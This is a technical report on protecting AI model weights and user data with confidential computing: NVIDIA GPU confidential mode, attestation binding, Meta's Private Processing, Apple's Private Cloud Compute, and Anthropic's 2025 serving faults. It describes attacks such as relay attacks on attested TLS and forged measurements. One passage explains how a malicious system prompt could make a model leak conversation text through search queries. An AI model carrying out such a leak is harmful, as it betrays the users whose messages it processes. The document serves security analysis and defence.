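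In September 2026, the confidential computing company Opaque published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that ties a model's weights to approved hardware. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*), so the demonstration didn't test the hardware the standard depends on.

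Anthropic bought Opaque the following month (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*). According to LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026), Anthropic wants the technology to make AI agent workflows more secure. The purchase also gives it expertise in protecting model weights, whether or not that was the main reason.

Confidential inference may soon be needed outside the cloud. In December 2026, Amazon's cloud division and Anthropic announced that they were bringing frontier models to customers' own premises (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*). Pattern Labs and Anthropic had listed on-premises deployment as a use for confidential inference, since a developer could deploy a model without sharing the weights with the customer. But on-premises deployment also puts the servers in buildings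 that neither the developer nor a large cloud provider controls, where a customer's staff could have far more time to tamper with the hardware than a technician in a guarded data centre.

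## NVIDIA's confidential GPUs

An ownership table covers the main processor's memory, but a GPU has its own memory, which must hold the weights unencrypted while the GPU computes with them. On an ordinary server, the GPU makes its memory and control registers accessible to the host processor through ranges of addresses. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security study of NVIDIA's design, explains that administrators can read and change both.

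KingsGuard doesn't solve this problem. Its drivers run outside the enclave, and Allaqband and colleagues assume that devices can't read enclave memory, so using a GPU would mean releasing the weights to the host. Encrypting the weights first wouldn't help, because an ordinary GPU has nowhere to keep a key that its driver can't reach. Allaqband and colleagues didn't propose KingsGuard for this purpose, but as described, it could protect a language model only if the model ran entirely on the main processor.

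### Closing the GPU to the host

NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, and kept it in Blackwell (the B200 and B300). The mode works only with a confidential virtual machine on TDX or SEV-SNP. The hypervisor assigns the GPU to that virtual machine, and NVIDIA's driver runs inside the virtual machine, where the host can't read the driver's memory.

NVIDIA has published only an outline of how this works. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed the rest from patents and by instrumenting the open-source parts of the driver. The GPU starts up like this:

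1. A small security processor on the GPU boots from code fixed in the chip. The driver hands it the firmware for the GPU's management processor, and it verifies NVIDIA's signature before that firmware can run.
2. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret. From it they derive separate keys for each kind of traffic and each direction, 44 in all on an H100.
3. The GPU turns on a firewall that shuts the host out of nearly all its control registers and out of a protected region that takes up most of its memory.
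4. The GPU signs a report containing hashes of its firmware and configuration. Certificates link the signing key to a secret that NVIDIA burned into the chip.
5. A verifier checks the certificates, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. If everything matches, the user can set the GPU to accept work.

The weights then pass through a staging buffer in memory that the host can read. The driver encrypts a block of weights inside the virtual machine and places it in the buffer. The GPU fetches the block, then checks and decrypts it inside the protected region. Each transfer advances a counter used in the encryption, so the check fails if the host replays a block it recorded earlier. The link therefore has freshness, which TDX and SEV-SNP don't provide for main memory.

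To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million positions in an H100's register space from the host. In ordinary mode 7.94% of them returned a value, compared with about 0.02% (1,042 positions) in confidential mode. Nobody outside NVIDIA knows what all of those 1,042 registers do, and Gu and colleagues want the company to explain why they need to remain readable.

Confidential mode also closes most debugging access. Asad and Grunseid (2026) report in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that NVIDIA's profiling tool stops recording GPU activity and that the GPU restricts its fine-grained timers so that they can't leak secrets. Asad and Grunseid had to switch on a debug mode to time individual operations. As with SGX and TDX, a developer should refuse to release a key to a GPU in debug mode.

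Accounts differ on whether the GPU encrypts its own memory. Asad and Grunseid write that it does, but Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, write that a firewall controls access and the contents are not encrypted, which fits the very small slowdown they measured for work inside the GPU. Encryption matters less here than it would for the main processor because the GPU's memory sits in the same sealed package as the chip, with no socket where someone could insert a device like DDRop. NVIDIA excludes attacks that open the package, and Gu and colleagues expect such attempts would often destroy the chip.

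### Binding the two reports

The developer now has two signed reports, one from the processor on the virtual machine and one from the GPU on itself. The weights can still be exposed even if both reports are genuine.

A developer who verifies only the processor's report knows that the approved program is running in a real enclave, but the GPU next to it may be in ordinary mode or have old firmware. Unless the program also checks the GPU, it could copy the weights into memory that the host can read.

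Verifying only the GPU's report fails differently. The GPU protects data from everyone except the holder of the session keys, which could be a driver in an ordinary virtual machine that the host controls. The host would then receive the key to the weights and could decrypt them without attacking the GPU.

Verifying the virtual machine and the GPU separately isn't enough. A host could start the approved virtual machine with an unprotected GPU and forward a report from a genuine GPU in another server. As *EnclaveX* (2026) describes, the GPU signs a random number along with its evidence. This rules out an old report but doesn't show which virtual machine is using that GPU.

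*C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential machines, treats the processor as the anchor and puts the GPU's evidence into one combined report for each machine. A developer could make the connection tight by having the approved program collect the GPU's report, confirm that it comes from the GPU at the other end of its own encrypted session, and place a hash in the field that the processor signs:

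d = h(r ‖ P ‖ G)

where r is the verifier's random number, P the enclave's public key and G the GPU's report. The measurement shows that approved software did the checking, and d shows which GPU it checked.

This makes the GPU's evidence only as trustworthy as the processor's. An attacker who can forge a launch measurement, as Mior and DDRop allow, could run a rogue virtual machine with a genuine GPU attached. The GPU's report would be accurate, the combined report would pass, and the rogue machine would receive the key.

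### Links between GPUs and direct attachment

A large model may need several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between them. On Hopper, NVIDIA handled this by giving one customer a whole group of linked GPUs. This mode encrypts traffic to the main processor but, for performance reasons, not traffic over NVLink. Someone who could tap the links or switches between the GPUs could therefore read or alter that traffic.

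Blackwell encrypts these links, and it can divide one set of switches among several customers, in groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. Yin and Wang ran two confidential virtual machines at once on a B300 server, each with two GPUs. Each machine could detect only its own pair, and data moved within a pair at 510 GB/s. But the host still runs the software that sets the routes through the switches, and a customer can't verify that software, its configuration or the routes. Encryption should stop a bad route from revealing the weights if each GPU agrees on keys with the right GPUs. Yin and Wang checked that the groups worked and stayed separate in normal use, but didn't test them under attack.

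Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO may eventually eliminate the staging buffer. They let an approved device read and write an enclave's memory directly, while hardware encrypts the connection. Trusted components authenticate the device and pass the evidence to the virtual machine, which decides whether to admit the device. Software no longer has to encrypt the transfers, so there are fewer chances to leave data unencrypted by mistake.

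Attaching the GPU directly also requires more trust in the device. A compromised GPU can currently see only what the driver sends it, whereas a directly attached one could read any private memory open to it. On AMD, the protection would depend more on the IOMMU, whose checks the BreakFAST attack disabled. Gu and colleagues reported in early 2026 that NVIDIA's driver still used staging buffers on both generations. Linux had only just added initial support for link encryption and device authentication, in version 6.19.

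### Who controls each layer

NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture for companies that want to run proprietary models in environments their customers control. Five of the parties that NVIDIA lists control the protected system or the data entering it:

| Party | What it controls | What the others trust it to do | What it must not obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, contents of the virtual machine's image, conditions for releasing the key | Define the approved program | The customer's stored data and logs |
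| Customer that owns the data | Who may use the service, what data enters, what the logs keep | Set the rules for its data | Unencrypted weights and model keys |
| Platform operator | Servers, host firmware, GPU assignment, network | Keep the service running and launch it correctly | Weights, keys and the contents of running memory |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Start-up code in the image, attestation client, measurement tools | Implement the protection correctly and patch it | Model keys, unless it also runs the key service |
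| Key-release authority | Reference values and the verifier's rules | Apply the rules and keep an audit trail | Control of the host or virtual machine, by default |

Although the platform operator has the most physical control, it needs to be trusted the least. It can switch the service off but shouldn't be able to read anything.

The chipmakers don't appear on NVIDIA's list, though every other party depends on them. NVIDIA signs the GPU's firmware, issues the certificates, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service. If NVIDIA, by mistake or under legal pressure, approved firmware that leaked weights, the firmware would pass every check in the start-up sequence. Intel or AMD holds a similar position for the virtual machine.

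The architecture doesn't protect against side channels, physical attacks, flaws in the inference program or an application that logs prompts. Excluding physical attacks leaves a large gap for servers on a customer's premises. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Dell and SpaceXAI already use Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights there.

### What outside researchers could inspect

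Gu and colleagues examined six routes by which data moves between the virtual machine and an H100. They don't report recovering any weights or prompts, but they found several places where NVIDIA had added encryption to an older mechanism and left parts of it exposed:

- The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU's management processor, but not the queue positions. A host can follow the sequence of commands and might be able to make the GPU repeat, reorder or skip some.
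- Larger memory transfers through the management processor take longer, so timing can reveal their size.
- The driver signs its commands to erase freed GPU memory, but nothing protects the signal that the erasure has finished. A host could interfere with that signal.

They reported all of this to NVIDIA.

Gu and colleagues couldn't inspect the most important route, in which NVIDIA's CUDA software copies the weights to the GPU and launches the model's calculations, because the relevant parts of the software are closed source. They watched it fetch encryption keys and call an encryption library, then had to infer the rest. In their summary, they list both the confidentiality and the integrity of this route as unknown.

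Asad and Grunseid counted 17,505 decryption calls, covering 8.44 GiB, while a program copied 8.25 GiB from a GPU to the virtual machine. This adds a little evidence that the software encrypts all bulk data. But weights travel in the other direction, from the virtual machine to the GPU, and counting calls can't establish that the software handles its keys correctly.

Gu and colleagues also could not read the firmware inside the GPU. Their platform supported only one confidential GPU at a time, so they did not test the links between GPUs either. The design looks sensible, but few outsiders have been able to check the implementation for mistakes. This leaves the developer in much the same position as with AMD's security processor before researchers found the attacks on its ownership table.

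### What confidential mode costs

Published slowdowns from confidential mode range from about 1% to almost 40%. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found small losses on the H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found larger ones on an H100 rented from Google. Each baseline in the table is the same model on the same type of GPU with confidential mode off. Servers process simultaneous requests in batches, so the number of requests in progress roughly indicates batch size.

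| Source | Hardware | Model and load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama 2 7B, various batch and input sizes | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, 128 requests in progress, default settings | 21.5% |
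| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | Same, with overlapping turned off in both modes | 1.2% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, 64 requests in progress, unmodified software | 38.9% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests in progress, tuned software | 2.8–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | Same | 1.5% |

(Wang and colleagues give their own losses as 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide by the confidential server's throughput instead of the ordinary server's.)

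The arithmetic barely slows down. Yin and Wang's B300 multiplied large matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. The slowdown comes from communication between the processor and the GPU, which happens many times for every token.

Asad and Grunseid trace most of it to the commands that start each piece of work on the GPU. Submitting one took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, so

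extra time per step ≈ number of submissions × 12 microseconds

For Qwen3.5-9B with a batch of 8, a step involved about 185 submissions and took 6.8 milliseconds in confidential mode instead of 4.5. Larger batches spread this fixed overhead over more requests. A server can also record a whole step in advance and submit it as one command. In a synthetic test, recording reduced the confidential step from 2.41 times the ordinary time to 1.04 times.

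Yin and Wang instead attribute the slowdown to small copies. In their profile, 1,138 copies to the GPU took an average of 1,389 microseconds each, up from 32, and accounted for nearly all the lost time. Servers normally hide such copies by overlapping them with computation, but confidential mode makes the software wait for each copy to finish. Turning overlapping off raised the confidential server's throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. The 1.2% in the table somewhat understates the remaining loss, because the confidential server is still about 9% slower than the ordinary server with overlapping on, which reached 4,522 tokens per second.

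The two teams used different models, chips and batch sizes, so each may be right about its own case. Both teams work for companies with an interest in confidential computing (Confidential.ai and Phala), and most of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs. I still expect the low figures to be achievable, because both teams also published their bad figures and showed which software changes removed them.

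Encrypting the links between GPUs takes roughly 10% to 18% of the links' bandwidth. GPUs exchange the most data while processing a prompt, so the loss is larger when answers are short. MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs lost 14.4% when its answers were 256 tokens long, against about 3% at 2,048 tokens. Using four GPUs instead of eight reduced the loss and kept 94% of the throughput.

Loading is slower too. A B300 needed 287 seconds to load a 59 GiB model with the default software. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds by running several encrypted transfers in parallel and preparing them in advance. A developer that restarts servers often to install security fixes would notice the difference.

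### Accelerators that don't trust the host processor

NVIDIA's design needs a confidential virtual machine because the driver inside it holds the session keys. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for one. It trusts only the accelerator, a Huawei Ascend 910A, and treats the entire host, including its processor, as hostile. *GUARDAIN* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues) describes a later version that gives the model's owner and the data's owner separate encrypted channels to the chip.

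The host still runs the usual AI software and driver, but handles only encrypted weights and data. An inference goes like this:

1. The host copies the encrypted model and input into the accelerator's memory, along with a list of tasks, such as "multiply these two matrices".
2. The accelerator removes the host's access to that memory.
3. It checks the task list and the code for each task against what the model's owner approved. Without this check, a malicious host could add a task that copies the weights back out.
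4. It decrypts the model and the input, and runs the tasks.
5. It encrypts the result, then gives the host access to the memory again.

The model's owner never relies on a processor's attestation report here, so an attacker would gain nothing by forging one. A DDRop board on the host's memory would expose only encrypted data. The attacks that do the most damage to NVIDIA's design therefore don't apply, although a flaw in the accelerator's firmware would be just as serious.

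Dhar and colleagues measured a slowdown of 0.91% for a model with 125 million parameters and 0.028% for one with 8 billion, both with inputs of about 2,000 tokens. These figures come from a much slower chip than a B200, so they can't be compared with those in the table. A fixed delay causes a smaller percentage slowdown when the computation takes longer.

The prototype is also far from ready to serve frontier models. The 910A has 32 GB of memory, while the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 GB at 16 bits each. The design serves one tenant at a time. Dhar and colleagues argue that this loses little because a large model fills the chip anyway, but a public service batches prompts from many users who don't trust one another. They also leave side channels out of scope. Because the design depends on modified firmware, a developer can't add it to rented accelerators. The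 chip's manufacturer would have to build it in, and most of the team works for Huawei, which makes the 910A.

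## WhatsApp Private Processing and Apple Private Cloud Compute

Meta and Apple both run AI services in which the user's device verifies the server before sending any data. Meta's Private Processing handles AI features in WhatsApp, whose ordinary messages Meta can't read. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests that are too demanding for the model on a phone or laptop. Both companies aim to protect users' data rather than model weights, but a developer renting servers would need to make many of the same checks. Outside researchers examining Private Processing have also shown how such checks can fail.

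### What the phone checks

WhatsApp uses Private Processing to summarise unread messages and suggest wording. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company updated in October 2026, describes SEV-SNP virtual machines with NVIDIA H100 GPUs. A request goes like this:

1. The phone obtains a token showing that it runs the real WhatsApp, without revealing whose phone it is.
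2. It asks for a connection through a relay run by another company, currently Fastly, which removes the phone's network address.
3. Meta's gateway picks a server without knowing who is asking.
4. The confidential virtual machine on that server generates a new key pair and obtains an attestation report. It returns the public key and the report together in a certificate.
5. The phone verifies the certificate, and only then sends the messages.

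The first three steps make it hard to target one person. An attacker who controlled a single server couldn't steer a chosen user's messages to it.

Meta lists seven checks for step 5, some of which overlap. In substance, they come to this:

| The phone confirms that | Without this check |
|---|---|
| The report includes the random number the phone just sent | An attacker could replay an old report |
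| The report includes a hash of the server's public key | The host could substitute its own key |
| Certificates link the report to AMD | Anyone could write a report without an AMD processor |
| The firmware is recent enough and the settings are approved | The server could have known flaws or allow debugging |
| Cloudflare has signed the hash of each piece of software | Meta could run a build that nobody else knew about |
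| No piece of software has expired or been withdrawn | The host could start an old release with a known flaw |

The phone verifies only the first machine it reaches. That machine passes parts of the request to others that run the language models, and it checks their reports itself. When a virtual machine with a GPU starts, it checks the GPU against NVIDIA's reference values and shuts down if they don't match. The phone relies on the approved software to do all this properly. Users can turn on a log in the app of every enclave that processed their data.

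Meta also states that the H100's memory isn't encrypted, which supports Yin and Wang's account.

### The public log

The processor's measurement covers the firmware, the kernel and the initial file system. Application containers, models, prompts and compiled GPU code arrive later. A loader inside the measured system checks the hash of each one before using it, and the attestation includes the result.

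The phone must still determine which hashes to accept. Meta releases a new base image every week, so it submits the hash of each release to Cloudflare rather than storing a list in the app. Cloudflare signs the hash and adds it to an append-only log. The phone has Cloudflare's public key and accepts any current hash with a valid signature in the right category.

The log deters Meta from releasing a malicious build but doesn't prevent it, because Cloudflare signs each build's hash without reviewing the software. If a build copied everyone's messages, Cloudflare would still sign its hash and phones would accept it. The hash would stay in the log, and Meta has promised to give researchers the program behind each entry, but somebody would still have to find the backdoor. Meta may also withhold a program, typically for up to 90 days, if it contains a security fix that another company hasn't yet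 published.

Outsiders also have to trust Cloudflare to show everyone the same log. Many public logs avoid this by arranging their entries in a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers the two below it and the top hash covers everything. Anyone with the top hash can use a short proof to confirm that an entry is in the log. For a million entries, the proof takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A similar proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one. Meta called its record a "third-party ledger" in its announcement, *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), but according to a footnote in the white paper, it is a simple log without such a tree. Meta would still need Cloudflare's help to hide an entry.

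Base images expire after some weeks and models after some months. Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn software every three hours, and each list's signature is valid for 24 hours. A host that held back newer lists could therefore keep a withdrawn image in use for up to about a day.

Meta keeps its models and system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model) private and publishes only their hashes in the log, so researchers can't inspect them. Neither contains program code, so neither can open a network connection, but both can influence what leaves the enclave because some features let the model search the web. The model writes the search queries, which go unencrypted to Meta and then to a search company. Each query can be up to 100 characters long, and the model can send five per prompt. A malicious system prompt could therefore make the model put up to 500 characters of a conversation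 into searches, and researchers reading the published programs wouldn't see the instruction. The user could notice, since WhatsApp displays the queries, and can turn web search off.

### What the auditors found

The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed Private Processing before launch and found 28 problems, eight of them high-severity (Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026)). NCC Group (2025), another security firm, reviewed the design, the attested connections and the GPU configuration. Trail of Bits describes four of its findings in detail:

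| Problem | What an attacker could have done | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The system loaded configuration files after the measurement | A Meta insider could have made it run extra code | Allow only safe characters and reject dangerous settings |
| The measurement left out tables that describe the machine's hardware | A malicious hypervisor could have invented devices with access to protected memory | Verify the tables during start-up |
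| The phone took the firmware version from the attestation report | Compromised old firmware could have claimed to be new | Read the version from AMD's certificate |
| The report contained nothing from the current connection | Someone who broke into one enclave could have reused its report and keys indefinitely | Include a random number from the phone |

In all four cases, the report would have passed the phone's checks. The mistakes were in what Meta measured and how the phone read the results, not in AMD's ownership table.

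Given the third finding, a developer's verifier for SEV-SNP should enforce minimum patch levels using the version numbers in AMD's certificate, which the firmware can't change.

Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely before launch and four partly. It left the other eight unfixed, all of low or informational severity, and explained why in the published audit. Trail of Bits thinks Meta would have found many of the problems if it had tested what happens when a component misbehaves or receives malicious input.

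Because of physical attacks, the auditors also asked for tighter control over which processors a phone should trust. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in the log. Like Sakurai's scheme, this prevents attackers from using keys extracted from machines elsewhere, but it doesn't protect against an interposer inside one of Meta's own servers. When Trail of Bits wrote about the audit in April 2026, outsiders still couldn't fully reproduce Meta's images from source.

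### A genuine report on the wrong connection

Private Processing delivers its attestation report through TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two ends agree on secret keys and the server presents a certificate. Several products put the attestation report in that certificate, a method called intra-handshake attestation.

A client using this method may verify a genuine enclave but be connected to another machine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) states that the environment the client approves must also be the one that receives its data. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden has led the work showing how products fail to meet this requirement. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) described diversion attacks, which send the client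 to a server other than the intended one. Sardar then worked with Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet on relay attacks, in which an attacker passes off a genuine enclave's report as its own.

The weakness lies in the value that the enclave adds to its report, which is commonly

d = h(n ‖ P)

where n is a random number from the client and P the enclave's public key. This ties the report to P but not to the secret keys of the connection. Anyone who obtains the private key that matches P can therefore stand in for the enclave, and the client can't tell.

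The three researchers modelled seven such binding methods in ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for attacks. Four used a single value: the random number from the TLS handshake, a separate random number for attestation, the server's public key, or a value that TLS can derive early in the handshake. The other three combined these values. All seven allowed relay attacks. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) names four affected implementations: Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium, and Meta's Private Processing. Sardar adds that Trail of Bits didn't use formal methods like these, which may be why its audit missed the problem.

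How much this matters depends on how the private key might leak. For methods that include the server's public key, the attack works only if the private key leaks, and an attacker who can extract a key from an enclave has already broken much of the enclave's protection. Meta's servers also generate a new key pair for each connection, so the attacker would have to obtain the key while the phone was connecting. A weak random number generator could make that easier. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) points to a flaw that made some AMD Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random values while signalling success, though it doesn't claim that the flaw compromised any of these products.

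The official vulnerability record, CVE-2026-33697, is narrower than the research. It covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, on both SEV-SNP and TDX (NVD's *CVE-2026-33697*). Its severity score is 7.5 out of 10, and the attack needs local access and is hard to carry out (OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026)). Sardar and colleagues compare this score with 5.9 for Fabricked and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores don't support that ranking well, because a relay attacker usually needs a leaked key first and Fabricked is one way to get it. Sardar and colleagues' count of 14 published advisories and vulnerability records also includes ordinary bugs, such as one that let Cocos AI's verifier accept an AMD report with no binding value.

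Sardar's preferred remedy is to attest after the handshake. In the version that Usama and Tiru (2026) presented in March, the enclave signs

d = h(P ‖ x)

where x is a value that both ends derive from the secret keys of their connection. An attacker in the middle has two connections, one to the client and one to the enclave, with a different x for each. The enclave will sign only the x of its own connection, so the report doesn't match what the client expects, even if the private key for P has leaked. Trail of Bits recommends a scheme of this kind too. It can't help if the attacker can read all the enclave's memory, because the messages are there as well.

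Vendors responded at different speeds:

| Date in 2026 | Response |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Cocos AI publicly acknowledges the attack |
| 22 July | The Consortium's proof of concept is archived |
| 23 July | The authors of the draft standard behind it withdraw the draft |
| 29 July | Edgeless Systems publishes an advisory for Contrast |
| 4 September | Privasys, another vendor, moves two of its products to attestation after the handshake |

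In September, Sardar and colleagues still considered both Contrast and Meta's service vulnerable. Meta's October white paper describes a report that covers the phone's random number and the server's public key, which is one of the seven methods. The white paper doesn't mention the research.

The Internet Engineering Task Force has a working group on this subject, SEAT. Its draft *SEAT Use Cases* (2026) cites the CVE and makes binding the report to the specific connection a security goal, but participants disagree about how to achieve it. A successor to the withdrawn draft still attests during the handshake, with a new binding value and an option to attest again later. Sardar, a co-author of the competing proposal, and colleagues object that the new value contains no shared secret. In the mailing-list thread *New Version Notification for draft-fossati-seat-early-attestation-00.txt*, a participant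 wrote that both designs prevent relay attacks. Sardar has a stake in the outcome, but his group has published its models for others to check.

The flaw doesn't break attestation itself, as Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* points out. Anjuna sells confidential computing and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the seven failures support it, since they all concern how an attestation report is tied to a connection. Sakurai suggests that proof of who owns the machine would also stop relay attacks, assuming the owner keeps physical attackers away. That assumption doesn't cover keys that leak through software, as in SKYFALL.

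### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

PCC began in 2024 on servers with Apple's own chips and ran only in Apple's infrastructure (Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers*). Each server starts from a system image that Apple has signed. If devices checked only the signature, Apple could sign a special build for one server and use it to read one person's requests. So Apple records the measurement of every production build in a public log, and its devices won't send data to a server whose measurement isn't in the log. Researchers can download the images and run them in Apple's virtual research environment.

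In June 2026, Apple announced it was extending PCC to Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that its new models draw on the technology behind Google's Gemini and that the most demanding tasks need NVIDIA GPUs. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) reports that the Google Cloud machines combine NVIDIA's confidential mode on Blackwell GPUs, Intel TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. Google owns the hardware, but Apple devices trust only software that Apple has approved.

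Apple supplements TDX with two other safeguards to keep Google out. It puts the host's firmware and operating system under the same public inspection as its own code, whereas most confidential virtual machines are designed to treat the host's software as hostile and leave it unexamined. For components that could leak user data, Apple also bases attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. DDRop needs a malicious hypervisor as well as a device on the memory bus, so the additional root of trust could make the attack harder to use. If a second chip reported the altered hypervisor, the forged TDX measurement wouldn't be enough. This depends on what each chip measures, which the announcement doesn't explain.

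The service also keeps attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input, so a bug in the inference program would be less likely to leak the keys a relay attacker needs. Sardar's group doesn't name PCC among the vulnerable products.

Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the fleet to guard against tampering in the supply chain. It promised to publish all the software for Google Cloud, as it does for its own servers, and to give researchers access to live machines in a research mode through its bug bounty programme. Not all the protections were ready at the announcement. Apple planned to phase them in during a summer preview and to publish a fuller security guide later in the year.

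### Who could notice a secret change

| | Private Processing | PCC on Apple's servers | PCC on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the servers | Meta | Apple | Google |
| Whose chips vouch for the software | AMD's and NVIDIA's | Apple's | Intel's, NVIDIA's and Google's |
| Who may inspect the software | Eligible researchers, except for models and prompts | The public | The public, under Apple's announced plan |
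| What stops an unlisted build | The phone rejects it | The device rejects it | The device rejects it |
| Who could spot a malicious listed build | Researchers with access to the programs | Anyone who studies the published image | Anyone who studies the published image |

Apple makes the chips in its own PCC servers, writes the software and decides what its devices accept, so a user has to trust Apple not to build a chip that misreports the software it is running. Meta would need AMD's help to deceive users this way, and its white paper excludes collusion with hardware vendors from its threat model. Apple partly offsets its greater control by letting far more people examine its software than Meta does. Control is more divided when PCC runs on Google Cloud, because Google runs the machines but can't approve the software.

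None of the three gives outsiders a way to open a server and look for an interposer.

### What a model developer can reuse

Like the phone, a developer's key service would verify a remote machine before releasing a secret, so all six of the phone's checks would apply. The checks would also be easier to keep current. Meta stores the minimum firmware versions in WhatsApp, so phones enforce a new minimum only after an app update, while a developer can change the rules on its own key service immediately.

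Neither service offers a worked example of hiding weights from the host. Meta owns both the models and the servers in Private Processing, and its list of what the system protects starts with messages and omits weights. The loader checks that a model matches its logged hash, which stops the host from swapping the model, but the white paper describes no encryption that would stop the host from copying it. PCC on Google Cloud is closer to a developer's situation because one company's models run on another's machines. However, Apple's promises there concern user data, and Google helped to build the models.

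Some of the protections lose their value when the secret is the model. Anonymous routing works because an attacker with one compromised server can't choose whose messages arrive there. But every server that runs a model has the same weights, so an attacker who wants the weights can target any of them. Private Processing also discards a conversation when it ends, while the weights have to stay in memory as long as the server answers requests. A relay attack on key release could expose the whole model, whereas one on a phone exposes a single user's session.

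A public log is also less of a deterrent against weight theft. Meta and Apple have reputations to lose if researchers find a malicious build months later, and discovery would end the spying, but it wouldn't recover stolen weights. The developer therefore needs to inspect each build before adding its measurement to the key service's list, instead of accepting any build that appears in a log. A log would still help against the developer's own insiders. If someone misused the company's signing key to approve a build, the serving team could notice an entry they didn't recognise, provided the key service refused any build that wasn't logged.

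## Anthropic's 2025 serving faults

Meta's and Apple's checks let a phone confirm which software a server is running, but not whether that software works properly. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving stack made its Claude models give worse answers to some users. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes all three to changes its engineers had made. Nobody had attacked the servers or swapped the models.

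Anthropic serves Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, using NVIDIA GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. The faults overlapped in time:

| | Misrouted requests | Corrupted output | Dropped tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Ordinary requests went to servers set up for prompts of up to a million tokens | Misconfigured TPU servers gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare | New code exposed a TPU compiler bug that could discard the likeliest token |
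| Platforms | All three | Anthropic's API only | Anthropic's API only |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
| Share of requests | 0.8% at first and 16% in the worst hour; at most 0.18% on Bedrock and under 0.0004% on Vertex AI | Not published | Not published |
| Duration | 5 August to 4 September, with the last platform fixed on 18 September | 25 August to 2 September | Late August to 4 September on Haiku 3.5 and 12 September on Opus 3 |

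The small percentages understate how many people noticed. During the routing fault, about 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Routing was also "sticky", so a user sent to a wrong server once would probably be sent there again.

Anthropic found all three faults because users complained. The first complaints, in early August, looked like normal variation, and Anthropic began investigating late that month only because the complaints kept increasing. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Complaints jumped on 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the jump to the change.

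A mismatch in numerical precision caused the dropped tokens. A model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token and choosing at random among the most likely. Claude computed these probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the TPU compiler converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. The values 0.4010 and 0.4005 round to the same number in this 16-bit format but remain distinct in 32 bits. Two steps could therefore rank different tokens first, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped from the candidates.

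Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In August 2025 it replaced the workaround with a rewrite meant to fix the cause. The workaround had been hiding a worse bug, which made a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens return completely wrong results for some batch sizes. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic has since moved to an exact method that is slightly less efficient.

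### What a load-time check would have shown

Anthropic doesn't report whether these servers used attestation. If they had, a signature check would have passed every time, because Anthropic would have signed the faulty releases itself.

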